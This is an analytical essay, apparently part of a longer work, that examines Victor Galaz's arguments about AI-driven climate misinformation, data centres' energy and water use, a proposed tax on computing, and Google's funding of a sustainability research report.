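*AI could create a perfect storm of climate misinformation* (Galaz, Metzler and colleagues, 2023) uses "misinformation" for unintentional falsehoods and "disinformation" for deliberate ones. Both reach people through recommender systems, which choose the posts and accounts each user sees. Companies design these systems to keep users engaged, and reactions are the easiest sign of engagement to count. In an invented example, a careful post about sea-level rise gets six likes from its first 100 viewers, while a false one that blames wind turbines for dead whales gets three likes and 15 furious comments. A system that ranks posts by reactions will show the second post to more people, even if most of the comments are corrections.

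The book's example of data collection is Facebook's emotional reaction buttons, which provide more detail than a like does. With enough of these clicks, a model can predict what will make a particular user angry. The data are still crude, since someone who clicks the angry face under a report about a flood may be angry with oil companies or with the reporter.

Strong feelings can help climate action as well as hinder it. Emotional posts helped the school-strike movement Fridays for Future gain millions of supporters, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *How AI influences climate emotions and actions* (2025), which describes a study led by Galaz. The same networks can also spread climate anxiety and hostility between political groups. In an announcement by the Beijer Institute (2025), Galaz and his co-authors warned that using emotional AI for climate action could amount to psychological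 manipulation, particularly if people do not know it is being used.

Social bots, automated accounts that imitate people, can make a post look popular. Asheley Landrum, who studies science communication at Arizona State University, explained in DeSmog's *The ABCs of AI and Environmental Misinformation* that bots amplify misinformation before it goes viral and aim replies at influential users. Galaz's group studied tweets about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 and found that bots amplified messages both for and against climate action, especially those that appealed to emotions such as sympathy or humour. The presence of bots in a debate therefore does not show which side they help. Researchers still disagree about how much effect bots have.

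### What generative AI makes cheaper

Campaigns once had to pay people to write a different message for each audience. With GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, a user could paste in a few successful tweets from a particular political group and get new ones that denied climate change in the same style. Galaz, Daume and Marklund describe this use in *A game changer for misinformation*, along with two other advantages for campaigners. Varied messages get past tools that detect bots by looking for repeated text, and a small group can pose as a crowd. *Expert Assessment* (2025) lists fabricated scientific reports and expert testimony as further possible uses.

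Early chatbots did little to prevent this in two tests reported by DeSmog. In 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested Google's Bard on 100 false narratives and got misinformation on 78 of them, including all ten about climate. NewsGuard, a company that provides tools against misinformation, got GPT-4 to repeat all 100 false narratives it tested. The models are long out of date, and the tests measured what a chatbot would write on request, not what people publish and read. In one real case, in March 2023, the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think-tank, used an AI image of a dead whale and wind turbines to campaign against renewable energy.

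The whale picture fits a wider shift in climate disinformation, described in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), towards exaggerating what climate action will do to people's lives. A tool that writes for one audience at a time is well suited to such claims, because a driver, a farmer and a pensioner each have something different to lose.

### From false content to changed minds

More false content does not necessarily lead more people to believe false claims or act on them, because people have to see the claims first. Generative AI makes claims easier to produce, but people have no more time to read them, so much of the extra material may compete for the same attention. Galaz told DeSmog that volume still matters because it makes a message easier for someone else to pick up.

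In early 2025 Galaz told Cities 1.5 that he did not yet see big effects of generative AI on public opinion, though he called it "clearly a growing risk". *Improving sustainability science communication*, a Stockholm Resilience Centre chapter he co-wrote that November, still says only that generative AI may amplify climate misinformation. More alarming figures often don't measure effects on public opinion. For example, *Mapping Emerging Climate Misinformation Playbooks in the Global South* (2026) cites a World Economic Forum report in which AI-generated misinformation ranked second among global risks, at 53%, but that ranking measures how worried people are.

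False beliefs about the climate were common before ChatGPT could have had much influence. In a 2022 survey that Galaz, Metzler and colleagues cite, a third of respondents in the United States and Australia thought global warming was a natural phenomenon, and 24% of those in Brazil thought the temperature record was unreliable or rigged. Organised campaigns had promoted such beliefs for decades. An Australian Senate inquiry that reported in 2026 received evidence about undisclosed donations to think-tanks and about tactics like those of the tobacco lobby. Campaigns with money and contacts can use AI to spend less on writers, but they operated without it before. Galaz similarly says that misinformation is never a purely technological question.

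Some of the clearest evidence that AI can change people's minds comes from experiments in correcting false beliefs, several of them reviewed by Schäfer and colleagues. Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found that personalised conversations with a language model reduced people's reservations about climate change more than a fixed message about the scientific consensus did, and the effect was still present a month later. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that climate sceptics enjoyed talking to GPT-3 less than other participants did, but their attitudes moved further towards accepting climate change. Hornsey and colleagues (2025) also found that short conversations reduced scepticism, but the effects were modest and inconsistent, and they faded.

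A conversation may work better than a leaflet because the model can answer a person's specific objection. If so, a dishonest operator could use the same ability to spread doubt. The experiments do not show how well that would work, since the evidence supports what an honest chatbot says. They also tested people who had agreed to talk, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may look at a post for two seconds. Landrum expects people motivated to reject a correction to find reasons to do so, whether it comes from a chatbot or a fact-checker. Most follow-ups lasted weeks or a few months, and few studies compared the AI with equally well-made messages from people. In one project that did track behaviour, by Doudkin and colleagues (2025), AI easily persuaded simulated people but hardly changed what real people did.

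Misinformation can also do damage without changing what people think about the climate. Landrum worries most that, because convincing fakes exist, public figures can dismiss real evidence as fake. Galaz, Metzler and colleagues cite research finding that Americans already underestimate how many of their fellow citizens support ambitious climate policies, partly because of misleading media coverage. A few people with many bots could make that mistake worse by looking like a majority. What others appear to be doing affects people's behaviour, at least slightly. In a 2010 experiment on 61 million American Facebook users, messages showing which friends had voted raised turnout slightly. A supporter of a wind farm who thinks the whole town is against it may stay away from the planning meeting, even though an opinion poll would still count that person as a supporter.

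## AI's energy use and Galaz's proposals for redirecting AI

AI also affects the environment directly, because it needs electricity, water and hardware whatever people use it for. Galaz's main economic proposal is to tax these environmental effects and spend the money on better uses of the technology.

### Electricity, water and hardware

In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is about three and a half times the estimate for Bitcoin. Data centres' consumption rose by 17% that year, while the world's electricity demand grew by only 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Consumption by data centres that focus on AI rose by 50%.

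In April the IEA expected data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, around 3% of the world's total. By November it had raised its projection to roughly 1,000 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). It also expected data centres' emissions to rise by 70% by 2030 (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). Emissions would grow more slowly than electricity use because the electricity is getting cleaner. In its April analysis, the IEA expected emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, double the present level but still only about 2% of emissions from electricity generation.

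Galaz told Cities 1.5 that the digital sector's emissions stayed flat "for a very long time" and that generative AI is now pushing them up. However, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* found that data centres' electricity consumption grew by 12% a year over the five years to 2024, a period that began well before ChatGPT. Generative AI has probably sped up growth that was already under way.

Energy consumption is rising even though AI is becoming more efficient. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If simple AI text queries replaced all conventional internet searches, they would use less than 1% of data centres' electricity. But more people now use AI, and for tasks that need more energy. Generating a video or running an agent through a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

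Part of this is a rebound effect, in which efficiency lowers the cost of use, and the extra use that follows cancels some or all of the energy saved. If energy per task falls tenfold while total consumption rises by 50%, people must be running 15 times as many tasks, assuming the tasks stay the same. But some of the growth comes from tasks that models could not do before, which would have raised consumption even if costs had not fallen.

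Many data centres evaporate water to cool their servers, and the power plants that supply data centres also use water. In *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, Galaz and colleagues cite estimates that AI will increase water use in many regions, including some where water is already scarce. Evaporating a litre of water carries away about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a 100-megawatt data centre cooled only by evaporation would need roughly 3.6 million litres a day. Closed systems with chillers use much less water but more electricity. A global total would be a poor measure of the harm, because using 3.6 million litres a day does far more harm in a dry valley than beside a large river.

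Discarded processors and servers can also release lead, mercury and cadmium into soil and water, and people who live near electronic waste dumps often have no legal means of holding the companies responsible.

### Whether AI could save more than it uses

Optimists reply that AI's energy use is small compared with what it could save elsewhere. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of the energy the world's consumers use. That is nearly four times the electricity the IEA expects data centres to need in 2030.

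The estimate assumes that companies overcome the barriers to using AI more widely. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier. Limited access to data is another, since open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. The effect on emissions also depends on which energy source a company uses less of, because burning less coal cuts emissions far more than using less wind power.

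Rebound effects could also offset some of the saving. For example, a steelmaker that spends less on energy can lower its prices and sell more steel. The IEA estimates that economic growth driven by AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. The 3% saving would easily outweigh a 1% increase, but it would not cover a 4% increase even before counting the data centres. This comparison is rough because the two estimates make different assumptions about how people use AI. Galaz and colleagues call the net effect on emissions contested, and note that the favourable analyses depend on targeted investment and supportive climate policies. The IEA likewise finds that energy policy and technology affect demand much more than any growth AI might cause.

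Energy savings also do not account for the oil and gas that AI may help companies extract. Companies can use models to interpret seismic surveys, choose where to drill or predict when a pump will fail. Each use lowers costs, which can make previously unprofitable wells worth drilling. Galaz gave no figure for the extra fuel.

If AI led to extra oil extraction equal to slightly more than 1% of world production, burning that oil would emit about as much carbon dioxide as data centres do now. Data centres emit about 175 million tonnes a year, half the IEA's figure for 2035. Burning a barrel of oil releases a little over 0.4 tonnes, so about 400 million extra barrels a year would produce the same emissions. Some of the extra oil would replace oil from other wells, so the extra extraction would have to be larger to raise total emissions by that amount. The calculation makes Galaz's concern plausible,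 but it doesn't show that AI has raised production at all.

### A tax on computing

When Cities 1.5 asked Galaz for the one change he would make, he proposed something like a Tobin tax. In the 1970s, the economist James Tobin suggested a small tax on currency trades to discourage short-term speculation, and campaigners later adopted the idea as a way to pay for global causes. Galaz would tax companies on how much computing, water and carbon they use, and spend the money on projects that promote what he calls planetary responsible AI. He hopes this would change the incentives of companies and governments.

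He did not mention any rates. The table uses assumed rates for illustration, with electricity as a stand-in for computing. It leaves out water, which would add to the total.

| Part of the tax | Yearly amount | Assumed rate | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 485 terawatt-hours | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $4.85 billion |
| Carbon dioxide | 175 million tonnes | $10 per tonne | $1.75 billion |
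| Total | | | $6.6 billion |

This would be a great deal of money for sustainability research, but it is less than 2% of the more than $400 billion that five technology companies invested in 2025, so it would hardly slow them down. A much higher rate might, but it would leave less computing to tax. The calculation covers all data centres, including those that run email and hospital records. A tax on AI alone would raise less and would need a rule for telling AI from other computing, which is difficult because many services combine the two.

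Companies could avoid a national tax by moving their computing abroad. When Sweden taxed share trading in the 1980s, much of the trading moved to London. Training a model is also easy to move, since it does not have to happen near its users. If a company moved to a country with dirtier electricity, the tax could even increase emissions. For now, a shortage of grid connections makes moving harder, because a company that already has one will be reluctant to give it up. Governments could instead tax AI services where the customers are, as they do with sales taxes, but they would need to know how much computing each service used. The IEA is already asking technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically.

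The carbon part of the tax could also duplicate existing policy. Power stations in the European Union need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they pass on the cost in the price of electricity. A carbon tax on data centres would charge for the same tonne again, unless the government deducted any carbon price already paid. If the number of permits stayed fixed, the tax might not reduce emissions, because other companies could use the permits that power stations no longer needed. The tax would have more effect in places without a carbon price. Most power stations in the United States pay no carbon price, and developers there who cannot get a grid connection quickly are planning gas generators on site. The IEA expects data centres to have 15–27 gigawatts of such capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States.

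The tax also does not distinguish between useful and harmful computing. At the assumed rate, the tax on a gigawatt-hour would be $10,000 whether a university used it for a flood model or an oil company used it for a drilling model. The oil company could easily afford this, but the university might have to run fewer simulations. Some of the harms Galaz describes need little computing, so a campaigner who made a fake picture of a dead whale would pay a fraction of a cent. Public bodies would therefore have to favour useful projects when they spent the revenue, and technology companies would have strong reason to lobby them over which projects qualified.

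### Planetary responsible AI

Most definitions of "responsible AI" call for transparency, fairness and accountability. Galaz also includes AI's effects on the climate and the environment. His reason comes from a 2021 survey in which he and colleagues counted keywords in 186 sets of AI principles published by companies, governments and international organisations. Words about climate, sustainability and the environment were missing or much rarer than words about transparency, bias and accountability. These counts do not show what such documents contain now or whether anyone follows them. Galaz and colleagues left AI's own energy use and carbon footprint out of the paper because, they said, others had already studied them.

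The paper also explains why another principle might change little. Organisations had written more than 200 sets of ethical guidelines by then, but critics found them hard to enforce or turn into working rules for engineers. Galaz seems to accept this. He told the Beijer Institute in August 2025 that steering AI towards sustainability would require "moving from self-regulation to legal and economic measures" that make the industry measure and cut its footprint.

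His example of planetary responsible AI is ClimateIQ, a project at New York University's Urban Systems Lab that helps cities prepare for a changing climate. A conventional flood model uses the laws of physics to calculate how water moves through a city, which takes a lot of computing. ClimateIQ adds deep learning to speed this up. In a common version of the method, researchers run the physics model many times and train a neural network to imitate its results. The network can then estimate the effect of a new storm in a fraction of the time, so planners can compare many more scenarios. The estimates are less reliable for storms unlike any in the training data, which may be the storms a city most needs to plan for.

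ClimateIQ is an easy case because it has a good purpose and an efficient method. Most projects involve a trade-off, and adding the environment to a list of principles does not determine how much electricity or water a given benefit is worth. A chatbot that gives farmers good advice but runs on coal power in a dry region could count as responsible or irresponsible, depending on who weighs the advice against the environmental harm.

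### Algorithmic resistance

Galaz has a more demanding test for projects labelled "AI for Good". On Cities 1.5, he said to ask whether a solution will redirect resources, shift political influence or change norms in ways that transform the system. He thinks many such projects do none of these things. ClimateIQ could redirect resources if a city used its maps to repair the drains in a neglected district, but the maps do not give the district's residents more say over the budget.

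Galaz argues that such changes sometimes require "algorithmic resistance" because existing interests oppose them. He did not coin the term, but he wanted to give it more of an environmental angle. His examples include people in Chile, Uruguay and the Netherlands who have protested against data centres that would use their land, water and energy. The protesters ask whether anyone needs another data centre, and who gains and loses from it.

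These protests do better on the test because they can give local people some influence over a decision that companies and officials would otherwise make. The IEA counts social acceptance among the growing constraints on new data centres, along with shortages of chips and grid connections. But a company that meets resistance in one town may build in another where people are poorer or less organised. Even if a protest stops a data centre from being built, the demand for computing may not fall.

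Galaz's other example, which appears in the book, is Synthetic Messenger, an art and science project by the artist Tega Brain. It used a botnet, a network of automated programs, to find online articles about climate change and click every advertisement beside them. Galaz says it clicked millions of times. Many advertisers pay per click, so the clicks were meant to signal to publishers that climate reporting is profitable and encourage more of it.

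Galaz calls the project an "intriguing guerilla type of tactic" and does not know whether it would work on a large scale. It probably would not, because advertisers do not want to pay for clicks from programs and advertising networks try to filter them out. A publisher might receive nothing or even lose its account, and any money that got through would come from advertisers who had been deceived. Someone who wanted more climate denial could also direct the same programs to articles that promote it. As art, the project shows that advertising income influences which news gets written, but much more than awareness would be needed to change that.

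### A research report with Google's support

Galaz began work on *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* in November 2024, shortly before his book came out. The report looks at AI as a research method in eight areas: interconnected shocks, the Earth system, oceans, freshwater, nature's contributions to people, cities, science communication and collective decisions. Galaz and colleagues held a two-day workshop in Stockholm with more than 20 scientists, used an AI model to help with their literature review, and had experts assess the potential and the gaps in each area.

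The report draws five conclusions. AI could greatly speed up research across the sustainability sciences. It could also improve decisions and make environmental problems easier to understand. Researchers need to manage its environmental footprint, biases and unequal access. Responsible use in research is nevertheless an "urgent necessity", and pioneering uses could bring the breakthroughs needed for a sustainable future. The report acknowledges that other topics or a different group of experts might have led to different results. Many of the workshop's participants had developed or used AI in their own work, which may have made them more hopeful about it.

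The funding raises a similar concern. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, paid for the workshop, travel, research assistance and design. Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, provided more money through ClimateIQ and also supports Galaz and his co-editor, Maria Schewenius. Two authors, Drew Purves and Claudia van der Salm, work for Google DeepMind. They helped write the chapter on AI methods, which describes their employer's use of AI to cut the energy needed to cool its data centres as "a notable real-world success". Van der Salm also worked with Galaz and others on the summary, conclusions and recommendations.

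The report discloses all of this, and the funding does not make its findings wrong. Its chapter on risks, which Galaz wrote with Schewenius and Samuel Segun, discusses toxic waste, water shortages and the possibility that AI will increase emissions. But Galaz had told Cities 1.5 that solutions which challenge business as usual "will not come from arenas dominated by big tech". Most of the report's authors work at universities and research institutes, so Google did not dominate it, but Google paid for much of the work and its staff helped write the conclusions.

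The report's enthusiasm is compatible with the book's warning because they concern different uses of AI. Using a neural network to study coral reefs may be worthwhile even if an oil company's use of another to find oil causes more harm. The report deliberately leaves out how companies and governments should put AI into practice, the subject on which the book is most critical. But the book's warning also applies to research, because sustainability researchers will need more computing power if they use more AI. Unless public money pays for alternatives, they will become more dependent on the companies whose influence Galaz wants to reduce.

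The report's results are mixed by Galaz's own test. It redirected some of Google's money to sustainability research, though very little compared with what the company spends on data centres. It could change norms if research groups follow its advice to weigh the environmental and social risks of AI before using it. It does least to shift political influence, because it gave one of the leading AI companies a say in what sustainability scientists should do with AI.
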